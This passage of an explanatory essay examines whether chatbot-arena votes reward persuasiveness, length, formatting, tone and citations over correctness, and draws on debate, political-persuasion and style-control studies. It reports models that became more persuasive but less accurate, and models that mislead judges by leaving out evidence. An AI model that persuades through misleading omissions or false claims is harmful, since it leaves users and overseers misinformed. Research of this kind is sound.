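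Few battles are this clear-cut, since many prompts have no checkable answer. Suppose that only one battle in ten sets a correct answer against a wrong one, and that voters split evenly in the other nine. The polished model's 28-point lead when it fools voters then shrinks to about 3 points, and its 147-point deficit when they catch its errors shrinks to about 14.

Voters who like polish will presumably also like it when both answers are equally sound. Suppose voters choose the polished answer 60% of the time unless they catch it in an error, in which case they choose the plain one. The polished model then wins 0.6 × (1 − cd) of all votes, where c is the share of battles in which only the plain model is right and d is the share of voters who spot the error in those battles. If c is 10%, the polished model leads by 49 Elo points when half of the voters spot its errors, and by 28 when all of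 them do. It falls behind only if more than one vote in six comes from somebody who has caught it in an error. So when few prompts have checkable answers, voters who miss errors are a minor problem, and the fairness of the ranking depends far more on whether polish deserves the votes it gets.

The same formula explains why the problem could grow as models improve. Obvious mistakes tend to disappear first, so the remaining ones are rarer and harder to see, which lowers both c and d. Correctness then has less influence on the votes, even if no model becomes more persuasive. It also has less influence when people ask about subjects they know little about.

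This model of voting doesn't account for developers copying each other's polish, which would help the better answer. If two answers are equally polished, the voters who miss the error split evenly, so the correct answer wins if even one voter spots it. Polish therefore distorts a ranking only to the extent that the chatbots differ in it. The model also leaves out voters who think they have found a mistake in a correct answer, and their votes would hurt the better answer.

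### Debates, where an opponent can object

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) measured persuasion and truth together in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, a study of whether people could supervise models that know more than they do. Two models read a science-fiction story of about 7,000 tokens, then one argued for the right answer to a question about it and the other for a wrong answer. A judge who had not read the story followed three rounds of argument and picked an answer. Both debaters could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. For comparison, the researchers ran "consultancies", in which a single model argued for one answer, right or wrong, and answered questions instead of debating an opponent.

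Researchers rated 20 debaters by how often each convinced the judge, using the same 400-point formula as Arena. The debaters came from four language models. The researchers had made many of the debaters more persuasive by having them draft several arguments and keep the one that another model found most convincing. The more persuasive the debaters were, the more often the judge chose the right answer, because extra skill helped the side arguing for the truth more than the other side. In consultancies, however, more persuasive models made the judge less accurate.

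The table shows how often judges were right when the strongest model did the arguing.

| Judge | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The human figures for debate and consultancy come from 953 judgements by 21 people on 47 questions. Khan and colleagues read all 161 mistakes. In 74% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge failed to draw out key evidence that the consultant was leaving out, while in only 14% the judge went along with a consultant who offered no plausible evidence. In debates, judges usually erred because the correct side picked poor quotations. A lone persuader can therefore mislead people by leaving out evidence, which is hard to notice from the answer alone.

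The evidence linking persuasiveness to accuracy comes mainly from language models acting as judges. When people were the judges, the researchers compared three debaters. The strongest, rated 141, led to the best judgements, but the other two, rated 79 and −60, led to very similar ones. People and models may find different things convincing. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, studied online discussions in which the original poster confirmed whether a reply had changed their view. New content and assertive language swayed people more, while models gave more weight to closeness to the topic and surface formatting.

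The evidence that debate works better than a single speaker is stronger when the judges are people. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. Consultancy, which uses a single speaker, lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, and tended to make them more confident whether or not they were right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a more recent experiment, with the result stated in the title.

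### Political persuasion by a single speaker

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of persuasion and accuracy. It reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 models that tried to change their mind, and then rated their agreement again. There was no opposing model. The persuasive effect is the difference between participants' final opinions and those of a control group that had no such conversation. The researchers also used a model with web search to check 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. It rated 81% of them as accurate, and on a sample its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

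Several changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The table gives the main comparisons, in percentage points.

| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Choosing each reply with a reward model that predicts belief change | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
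| Telling Llama 3.1 405B to make up information | −0.7 (could be chance) | −2.5 |

The second and third rows are for openly available Llama models. The first row is the most relevant to arenas because both versions of GPT-4o were ordinary releases and, as far as outsiders know, OpenAI had not trained either to win political arguments. The researchers treat the two versions as equal in size, so they attribute the gap to the later stages of training.

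The best predictor of persuasion was the number of checkable claims a model made. Telling models to provide facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. It also led the newer GPT-4o to make more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Falsehood itself doesn't seem to have made the models more persuasive. For a given number of claims, conversations with more false ones were no more persuasive, and neither was the model told to invent things. The inaccuracy looks like a by-product of packing in more information. This is only mildly reassuring, since it also suggests that people didn't penalise the false claims much.

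Persuasiveness and accuracy can also rise together. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a set of models for conversation in the same way, and the larger ones were more accurate and also more persuasive, by about 1.8 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. The two no longer rose together when training or instructions changed.

Later experiments also suggest that the amount of information matters. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, models shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did. After about eight hours of coaching, the debaters still trailed by 4.1 points. The gap vanished when the researchers made the model write messages of about 50 words at human speed. Before that, it had averaged nearly 300 words with almost no delay. Because the researchers restricted length and speed together,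 the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

Persuasion favoured the truth in the debates but not in the political conversations, probably mainly because the debaters faced better-informed opponents. A debater who has read the same story can expose a false claim or supply a missing quotation, and gains by doing so. A member of the public talking about housing policy can object too, but usually has fewer facts to hand than the model. Khan and colleagues also capped each transcript at 900 words, partly because their model judges favoured longer arguments even when they were worse. The cap removed the advantage of length, which had worked so well in the political conversations. The measures of truth also differed, because the story questions had right answers, whereas the political statements were matters of opinion and only the claims supporting them could be true or false.

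An arena battle shares features of both debate and consultancy. The voter sees two answers, and if they give different dates for the same event, the voter can tell that at least one is wrong, which a single speaker's answer wouldn't reveal. But neither model sees the other's answer, so neither can point out the other's mistakes or omissions, and no software marks the genuine quotations. For questions that voters can't check themselves, a battle is probably closer to two consultancies side by side than to a debate.

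### Arena scores and measured persuasion

No published study appears to have compared models' arena scores with their measured effect on people's beliefs. The nearest is *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates* (2024), which had models debate each other on 25 topics, with GPT-4 as judge. The resulting ranking closely matched Chatbot Arena's from June 2024, with only about one pair of models in twelve in a different order. But the study did not measure whether the debates changed anyone's beliefs, and the models differed so much in size and capability that almost any sensible test would have ranked them similarly.

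Experiments on people usually cover too few models to compare with an arena ranking. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) measured how far four models shifted the views of 6,157 Americans on the minimum wage and on college tuition for illegal immigrants. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect, at 18.7 percentage points, followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8). If an arena ranked these four in the same order, the match would prove little, because two random orders of four models match one time in 24.

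The models' order also changed with the instructions. When the researchers simply told the models to persuade, GPT-5 had the largest effect, at 20.4 points. When they told the models to rely on information, GPT-5 had the smallest effect, at 11.0 points. The standard errors are 2 to 5 points, so the exact ranks are uncertain, but GPT-5's drop is consistent with a similar one for GPT-4.1 in their earlier experiment.

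Given this instability, a model may not have a general level of persuasiveness. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran 15 models through nine automated tests, most of which used another model in place of the person to be persuaded. Seven models came first on at least one test. Across the eight reliable tests, the average correlation between rankings was 0.25, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relation. Claude Fable 5.1 was in the top two on four of the five tests of persuasion by argument, but in the bottom two on all three reliable tests of manipulation, largely because it declined to take part. An arena score could therefore agree with one measure of persuasiveness and contradict another.

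Even a strong correlation between arena scores and persuasiveness would be hard to interpret, because capable models tend to be persuasive. In Dementaviciute and colleagues' study, rankings on five of the eight reliable tests correlated with general capability at between 0.58 and 0.90. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a strong positive correlation in conversations with people too. If capability correlated at 0.8 with arena scores and at 0.7 with persuasiveness (invented figures), arena scores and persuasiveness would correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 even if voters responded only to capability.

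A better test would compare models of equal capability that differ in persuasiveness. The two versions of GPT-4o come close, but OpenAI may have changed other things between them that voters liked. To avoid this problem, an experimenter could have one model answer the same questions twice, once normally and once with instructions to be as convincing as possible. Both versions would then enter blind battles. If the convincing version won more votes without being right more often, and kept its advantage on the questions it got wrong, voters would be rewarding persuasiveness in the sense that should worry people who rely on the ranking.

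## Do length, formatting and tone win votes, and does adjusting for them help?

Longer answers win more votes, and so do answers with more lists, headings and bold text. The data company Scale AI runs an arena inside its chat application, where it occasionally asks users to compare the model they are talking to with another. In its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), answers 2,000 tokens shorter than their rivals won 20% of the time, while answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare chatbots that AI agents had trained from the same base model. The longer answer won 72% of the votes that favoured one side.

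More capable models might write longer answers and win because those answers are better, so these figures don't show that voters like length itself. Arenas therefore try to estimate how much presentation affects votes after accounting for which models are competing.

### How style control works

LMSYS introduced style control in August 2024 because its ranking looked odd. The small model GPT-4o-mini placed very high, and Claude placed lower than people's experience of it suggested. The ordinary Bradley–Terry calculation predicts each vote from the strengths of the two models alone. Style control, as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains, adds a term for each measured difference between the two answers. With just length and bold text, the formula is

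log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + (length coefficient × length difference) + (bold coefficient × bold difference)

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds of winning, and one unit is about 174 points on Arena's scale. The four features LMSYS used were length in tokens and the numbers of headers, list items and bold passages.

For each feature, the program divides the difference between the two answers by their sum. An answer of 520 tokens against one of 500 gives 20/1,020, or about 0.02, while 40 tokens against 20 gives 20/60, or about 0.33. A reader would hardly notice a 20-token gap between two long answers, but it doubles the length of a very short one. The program then divides these relative differences by their standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary between battles. This makes each coefficient describe a difference of fairly typical size, so the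 coefficients for length and bold text can be compared.

The calculation can separate a model's strength from its style because no model always writes the longer answer. Suppose voters like two models, A and B, equally when their answers are the same length. A's answer is one standard deviation longer in four battles out of five, and shorter by the same amount in the fifth. With the length coefficient that LMSYS estimated, A wins 56% of the battles in which its answer is longer and 44% of the others, or 54% overall. An ordinary ranking would put A 26 points ahead, which was the gap between first and tenth place in the November table. Style control would attribute the whole lead to length and give the two models equal scores, because A does better than B only when its answer is longer.

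The calculation produces a coefficient for each model and one for each style feature. The model coefficients become the adjusted scores, which estimate how often each model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting. The style coefficients measure how strongly each feature is associated with winning, regardless of which model wrote the answer.

### What Arena found in 2024 and 2025

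The table gives the style coefficients from 2024, with their approximate value in rating points.

| Feature | All four features | Formatting only | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 (43 points) | – | 0.267 (46 points) |
| Lists | 0.031 (5 points) | 0.111 (19 points) | – |
| Headers | 0.024 (4 points) | 0.044 (8 points) | – |
| Bold text | 0.019 (3 points) | 0.056 (10 points) | – |

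Length mattered far more than any other feature. When LMSYS left it out of the calculation, the coefficient for lists more than tripled, because longer answers tend to contain more lists. Each feature's coefficient therefore depends on which others are included.

With all four adjustments, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. A version of ChatGPT-4o stayed first, and Llama 3.1 405B stayed 6th. On a subset of hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first, Llama 3.1 405B rose from 4th to 3rd, and GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th.

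How far a model moved in the rankings depended on its own style as well as on the coefficients. Adjusting for length alone raised Claude 3 Opus by two places, but adjusting for formatting alone raised it by eight. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that Claude uses headings and bold text sparingly. A model's style carries over from battle to battle, so collecting more votes doesn't average out its effect.

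In April 2025 the site extended the method to emoji and tone. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* used Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort the tone of answers into five classes, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Tone mattered much less once the calculation adjusted for the models, length and formatting. Its coefficients ran from −0.043 for negative answers to +0.029 for very positive ones, compared with 0.238 for length. The emoji coefficient was practically zero. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the adjusted ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

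Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time and mildly negative ones 65% of the time, so cheerfulness alone can't explain the results for tone. LMArena's example of a very negative answer bluntly but correctly tells a user that nobody has ever transported Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge. Its mildly negative example complains about the wording of a puzzle and then gets the puzzle wrong. If other answers were like these, some voters were responding to accuracy rather than tone.

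The finding on emoji also conflicts with *From Lists to Emojis*, in which Zhang, Xiong and colleagues describe strong biases towards lists, links, bold text and emoji in human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models. The effect of emoji may vary by setting, or it may be hard to separate from the effect of the cheerful tone that usually comes with them.

### What arenas adjust for now

Arena's leaderboard has shown style-controlled scores by default since May 2025, according to Huang and colleagues. The Arena score a developer quotes today is therefore normally adjusted, so evidence that raw votes favour long answers is not in itself an objection to the ranking most people see. Arena publishes its text, image-understanding, search and document rankings both with and without the adjustment.

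Arena has changed its method in settings where voters behaved differently. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the search ranking went back to showing unadjusted scores by default, because style had different effects there. In March 2026 the site began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles, and since May those votes have counted towards the rankings. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation, so Arena added a term for each bias. The second bias could arise because people get used to one company's style, or because they chose that company's model in the first place and like how it answers.

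Scale AI adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. Its users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, and Scale AI suspects they took the wait as a sign of careful thought. Slower models may also have done more useful reasoning, so adjusting for loading time could remove some real quality. With all three adjustments, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth, and GPT-5 Chat took the lead. OpenAI's o3 often sent plain text, and adjusting for formatting alone lifted it from ninth to fifth.

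Small arenas can't estimate the effects of length and formatting precisely. Huang and colleagues fitted the same four features as LMSYS to two rounds of voting, with 795 and 1,096 votes. Between the first round and the second, the coefficient for length rose from 0.17 to 0.39, and the one for bold text fell from 0.22 to −0.01. Style control still reduced the first-round lead of NVIDIA's own chatbot over the best agent-trained one from 21 points to one.

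### The French study

The most detailed analysis of style in arena votes, *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), uses French data from compar:IA, where Zilinskas works. It covers about 137,000 votes on 116 models, excluding ties. It measures only the text that users could see when they voted, since 11% of the conversations continued afterwards.

They counted five kinds of formatting and measured length, readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary. For variety, they relied on the share of different words within a 50-word window, averaged as the window moves through the answer, because the share across a whole text falls as the text gets longer.

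The table shows how much the odds of winning rise when one answer has one standard deviation more of a feature than the other. The figures are adjusted for which models were competing.

| Feature | Feature on its own | With other formatting | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (could be chance) |
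| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (could be chance) | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Varied vocabulary | – | – | +16.8% |

On Arena's scale, a 19% increase in the odds equals about 30 points. The final figures for bold text, length and vocabulary equal about 18, 14 and 27 points. The last column uses only the roughly 127,000 battles with complete measurements, but the smaller sample doesn't explain why the figure for bold text fell. In those same battles, bold text went with 20.4% higher odds before Zilinskas and colleagues added length and language.

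As in Arena's data, most of the estimates shrink as more features enter the calculation, because bold text, headers and lists tend to appear together in long answers and it is hard to tell from the votes how much each one matters. Zilinskas and colleagues trust only the results for bold text and varied vocabulary, which changed least when they altered the method, and they found that readability added almost nothing.

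Varied vocabulary is harder to interpret. It might reflect better writing, but an answer full of names and technical terms also has a varied vocabulary, and voters may like its specificity. Leaving out capitalised words, a rough way of excluding names, reduced the figure from 16.8% to 13.3%. Vocabulary also mattered more in long answers (16.5%) than in short ones (4.5%), while length mattered more in short answers (44.6%) than in long ones (6.3%). Perhaps very short answers benefit most from added content, and long answers from less repetition.

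The link between bold text and winning was weaker when users had exchanged several messages with the models. When the calculation included only formatting, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 30.1% higher odds of winning after a single question and 7.4% higher odds in longer conversations. When it also included length and language, these figures fell to 15.8% and 3.1%. The link between vocabulary and winning weakened much less in longer conversations, from 16.2% to 13.7%.

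Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that visual cues matter less once voters have seen how each model follows instructions and responds to corrections. But voters choose whether to continue a conversation, and those who do may have harder tasks or care more about the answer. Nine in ten of the votes came after a single question, so if the difference is real, most votes come from conversations where formatting matters more.

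Bold text was associated with winning in all 14 subjects that had enough votes to analyse, from education (15%) to politics and government (64%), although the estimates for smaller subjects are imprecise. The researchers also sorted prompts by task, using keyword rules they had not validated. The association was strongest in requests for advice (39%) and summaries (35%). The estimate for translations was negative but could be due to chance. Code blocks were associated with 13% higher odds of winning in programming tasks and 6% lower odds in writing tasks. Voters therefore seem to like some formatting more where it is useful.

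**Changes in rank.** Adjusting for formatting alone moved Mistral Large from 3rd to 24th place and GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th. With all the adjustments, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places. The changes were larger on compar:IA's public ranking, which uses a different set of votes and applies style control by default. On 27 July 2026, switching the control on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st place and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

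We can't tell from the coefficients whether French voters care about bold text while Arena's voters care about length, because "one standard deviation" means different things in the two calculations. Arena uses the relative difference between the answers, whereas Zilinskas and colleagues use the raw difference. If one answer has no bold phrases, the relative difference is 1, the highest possible, whether the other answer has one bold phrase (1/1) or thirty (30/30). The raw difference is thirty times as large in the second case. The two studies also controlled for different features, and their voters wrote different prompts. Both studies still found that presentation is associated with winning.

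### Are adjusted rankings closer to capability?

Adjusting for style clearly changes rankings, but whether it improves them depends on what they are for. If the aim is to rank models by capability, an adjusted ranking should agree more closely than the original with tests that don't depend on people's preferences.

Zilinskas and colleagues checked this with seven such measures. The broadest is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that the research institute Epoch AI builds from the results of many benchmarks. The table shows rank correlations with three versions of the compar:IA ranking.

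| Capability measure | Models in common | Raw ranking | Formatting control | Full control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
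| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Formatting control lowered the correlation in all seven comparisons. None of these changes is statistically clear, because the number of models is small. The seven results are also far from independent, because the same models appear in several rows. For the Epoch index, the change was −0.014, with a 95% interval from −0.079 to +0.054. Formatting control could have made the ranking slightly better or slightly worse, but a large improvement is unlikely.

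Full control did worse than formatting control on five of the seven measures. On the Epoch index, its correlation dropped by 0.081, with an interval that just includes zero (−0.199 to +0.005). Capable models probably write fuller and more varied answers, so full control removes some of the evidence of their capability. If length and vocabulary were unrelated to capability, removing their influence should have raised the correlation.

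The comparison covers only the 38 models with matching Epoch scores, which leaves out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, the two that moved furthest on the public ranking. The plausibility of the adjusted ranking doesn't settle whether style control helps. Style control puts GPT-5.3 above Mistral Medium, as most people who follow AI would expect, but it also leaves the small Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite well above the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro.

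Zilinskas and colleagues also compared compar:IA's rankings with four versions of LMArena's. Controlling for formatting brought compar:IA slightly closer to all four, although again none of the changes is clear. An adjusted ranking may therefore agree better with another arena's voters without agreeing better with capability tests.

A correlation of about 0.7 between votes and benchmarks may be fairly typical. In the first round of their experiment, Huang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between people's ratings of the ten agent-trained chatbots and the chatbots' progress on 12 benchmarks. All ten started from the same base model, so differences in size can't explain the agreement. The ratings agreed best with WildBench (0.95), in which a language model judges chat answers, but did not follow results in competition mathematics. The chatbot with the best score on one mathematics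 contest came eighth of ten with voters. With only ten chatbots, the exact figures are uncertain.

### Close on Arena, far apart on the Epoch index

A correlation across a wide range of models can hide large disagreements at the top. In September 2026, Arena's text ranking gave 1,505 points to Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,506 to Claude Fable 5, and in late November they were still one point apart.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 are about six points apart on the Epoch index. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6* gives that model a score of 156, and Epoch AI puts Fable 5 at 162.5, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8. The gap is approximate because the two figures may come from different updates of the index. The highest score on the index rose from 156.2 in early February 2026 to 162.5 when Fable 5 came out in June, so the gap equals about four months of progress at the frontier. Arena's text voters rated the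 two models almost the same.

Claude Opus 4.6 also ranked much higher on Arena's text ranking, where it was seventh in late November, than on the Epoch index, where it was 42nd. Arena estimates that voters would choose even its top-ranked model over Opus 4.6 only 53% of the time.

This doesn't mean that Opus 4.6 ranks where it does because its answers are persuasive. Arena's default scores already adjust for length and formatting, so those features are unlikely to be the main reason. The index uses hard tests in fields such as mathematics, while many arena prompts are requests that both models handle well. People might also like something about Opus 4.6's manner that style control doesn't measure. The scores alone can't show which explanation matters more, but they do show that a tie on the text ranking is poor evidence of equal capability.

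### Bias or quality?

Suppose answers with more bold text win more often, even when the same two models are competing. Voters might prefer the bold text itself, in which case style control removes a bias. Or a model might use bold text mostly when it has organised an answer well, and voters might prefer the organisation. Style control would then penalise models for writing better answers. The style coefficient would be the same either way, because the calculation includes the amount of bold text but no measure of how good each answer is.

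When LMSYS introduced its method of adjusting for style, it warned that a link between length and quality would distort the results. It gave the example of a reasoning question, where a model that works through the steps writes a longer answer and is also more likely to be right. Controlling for which model wrote each answer doesn't solve this, because the same model can write a complete answer to one prompt and a careless one to the next.

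Huang and colleagues' second round shows how hard it is to separate length from content. The chatbot that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had trained at first gave answers with a median length of 61 tokens. After further training, the median rose to 508 tokens, and the chatbot's length-adjusted score rose by 172 points relative to NVIDIA's chatbot. Either the longer answers had better content, which is plausible because the old ones were only two or three sentences long, or the adjustment did not fully capture what voters disliked about such short answers.

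The French data show signs of both explanations. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text has 29.1% higher odds of winning if the calculation ignores which model wrote it, and 11.0% higher odds in the full calculation, which includes model identity. Much of the raw pattern therefore comes from models that use a lot of bold text and also win more for other reasons. A model's average use of formatting correlates at 0.60 with its raw rating. Better models may format more, or formatting may raise ratings. We can't tell which from this correlation, because both numbers come from the same votes.

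Liu (2026) concluded in a blog post that the top of Arena's ranking had become "a beauty pageant". He predicted the winners of 98,000 Arena battles from 11 features of the text, such as word count and paragraph structure. Given one winning and one losing answer at random, his calculation ranked the winner higher 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. To try to remove the influence of quality, he also looked at battles between models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points. In those battles, the text features ranked the winner higher 58.5% of the time, compared with only 53% for predictions from the models' win rates.

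Liu's numbers don't support so strong a conclusion. Win rates are bound to predict votes poorly when the two models' rates are nearly equal, so style could easily predict them better. Two models that are equally good on average also don't write equally good answers to every prompt, and Liu did not measure whether each answer was correct or complete. The better answer may often be the longer or better organised one. And 58.5% is not far above guessing, so most of what decides these votes remains unexplained. The weight of word count also fell by 76% in close battles, which suggests that length had partly been a proxy for the strength of the model.

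### Experiments that change only the presentation

Only an experiment can separate the two explanations. LMSYS said in 2024 that it looked forward to randomised trials of length and formatting. Two years later, Zilinskas and colleagues recommended such trials, and no arena appears to have published one.

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) ran similar tests on reward models, using controlled rewrites to vary answers' length, confidence and other attributes. It also built a test set from Arena votes in which style conflicts with the preferred answer. Five reward models matched the voters' preference in 20% to 51% of those pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Most of them therefore followed style where voters had not, so results from reward models are a poor substitute for experiments on voters.

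Zilinskas and colleagues cite a 2018 review of 103 studies of teaching materials, with 12,201 participants. It examined headings, emphasis and other cues that highlight important material without necessarily adding content. On average, these cues helped people remember what they had read and apply it to new problems, and people reported less mental effort. At least some formatting therefore helps readers, and a voter who prefers it need not be making a mistake. But the participants were using teaching materials, not choosing between competing answers. The studies also don't show whether the amount of bold text in chatbot answers is anywhere near the amount that helps.

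An arena could test the effect of bold text without retraining any models. It could remove the bold formatting from one randomly chosen answer in each battle, keep every word the same, and count how often the untouched answer won. Because the choice would be random, differences in quality would cancel out over many battles. If the formatting were worth 18 points, as one standard deviation of bold text was in the French study, the untouched answer would win 52.6% of the time. An arena would need about 2,900 decisive votes, a tiny number for a site of Arena's size, to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect.

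Length is harder to test because shortening an answer by much also removes content. An experimenter could add or cut only repetition, and ask independent readers to confirm that the content is the same. If voters preferred the longer version, they would be rewarding length itself. If they preferred longer answers only when the extra text added something new, adjusting for length would remove part of what makes an answer good.

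## Do voters notice when an answer is wrong?

Voters who like long or tidy answers distort a ranking much less if they also notice mistakes. The main evidence that they do comes from Chatbot Arena's founders. Chiang and colleagues took random samples of 160 battles between GPT-4 Turbo and two weaker models, Llama 2 13B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, with whatever prompts visitors had typed. Graduate students at Berkeley, whom the researchers called experts, judged the battles again without knowing which model had written which answer. They checked the facts with a search engine, which took three to five minutes per battle.

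The table shows how often two judges chose the same answer. The last column is a rough calculation of how often they would have agreed by chance.

| GPT-4 Turbo's opponent | Judges compared | Same choice | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Voters and first expert | 72.8% | 75% |
| Llama 2 13B | Voters and second expert | 77.8% | 73% |
| Llama 2 13B | The two experts | 89.8% | 79% |
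| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Voters and first expert | 73.8% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Voters and second expert | 83.1% | 71% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | The two experts | 79.4% | 76% |

Chiang and colleagues concluded that the votes were of decent quality. They attributed most of the disagreement between experts to prompts with no right answer. Voters agreed with experts somewhat less often than the experts agreed with each other, which they thought was mostly because voters made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

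Much of the 73 to 83% agreement could be due to chance, because GPT-4 Turbo won most of these battles whoever judged them. Voters preferred it to Llama 81.2% of the time, and the first expert did 89.4% of the time. Two people choosing it independently at those rates would agree in 0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106, or about 75%, of battles. This estimate ignores ties, and samples of 160 have margins of error of around 7 points. Only the voters' agreement with the second expert in the GPT-3.5 battles is clearly better than chance. The experts' agreement with each other in those battles was barely better than chance, so the problem isn't limited to voters.

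Experts who checked the facts preferred the same model as voters did, but more strongly. On Arena's scale, GPT-4 Turbo led Llama by about 250 points among voters and by 330 to 370 among experts. Its lead over GPT-3.5 was about 200 points among voters and 270 to 370 among experts. Errors that voters overlooked probably made the models look closer than they were without changing their order, so votes are good enough to rank models this far apart. At the top of today's ranking, where scores are much closer, a small preference for one model's style could easily outweigh whatever difference in accuracy voters notice.

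Agreement about preferences also doesn't show that voters notice factual errors. The experts checked facts but recorded a preference, and someone can reasonably prefer an answer with one wrong date to an accurate answer that misses the point. Two people can also choose the same answer because they both like its layout. To test whether voters notice errors, researchers have to know where the errors are.

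### Citations that don't support the claim

In March 2025 the site opened Search Arena for models that search the web and cite the pages they find. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, analysed more than 24,000 conversations and about 12,000 votes on 13 models from its first seven weeks. Voters can click on the citations, which should make errors easier to catch.

Answers with more citations won more often. To check whether the cited pages supported the answers' claims, the researchers took about 100 conversations from each of eight kinds of request, such as looking up a fact or asking for a recommendation. They downloaded the cited pages and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to split each answer into claims with their links. The model then classified each linked page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or being irrelevant to it. Human experts checked some of these labels.

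The researchers counted the claims of each type in every answer and added the differences between the two answers' counts to the Bradley–Terry model, as style control does with length and bold text. The coefficient was 0.29 for claims that the cited page supported and 0.27 for claims to which it was irrelevant. A difference of typical size in these counts is worth about 50 and 47 points, respectively, on Arena's scale. Voters seem to have rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones.

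The coefficient for contradicted claims was not clearly different from zero, but the 800 conversations may have contained too few such claims to measure their effect on votes.

An irrelevant citation also doesn't make a claim false. Some of the claims in this group were inferences that went slightly beyond the cited page, and others cited a page on a related topic. The analysis can't show that the citations caused the wins, since answers with many citations may be better in other ways. They may also be longer, and length had an even larger coefficient (0.33). But length is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the number of citations still mattered in an earlier analysis of 7,000 of the votes, in which LMArena adjusted for length and type of source.

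Voters did better in another experiment by Miroyan and colleagues. They entered Gemini 2.5 Pro in the ordinary text arena with and without web search, and hid the citations. Over 544 battles the two versions did about equally well. But when users wanted to look up a fact, the version with search won more often, by a margin that chance would produce about one time in 80. Web search also made Gemini models much more accurate on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, so voters favoured the version that was more likely to be right. But they may simply have liked its exact dates and figures, which would impress a reader even if they were wrong.

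Accuracy on simple facts can't explain much of the Search Arena ranking. GPT-4o mini with search answered 91.2% of a sample of 500 SimpleQA questions correctly and won 29% of its battles, while Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 90.6% correctly and won 67%. All the models scored between 89 and 93%, too close together to tell apart with a sample that size. Only about a fifth of Search Arena's prompts were requests for a fact, and voters may have had good reasons to prefer Gemini on the rest.

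To check whether people were voting at random, three experts also judged 100 of the battles. They agreed with the voters 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with 50% for guessing. Voters were clearly responding to something the experts also saw, but this too is agreement about which answer was preferable, rather than which was correct.

### Experiments with known errors

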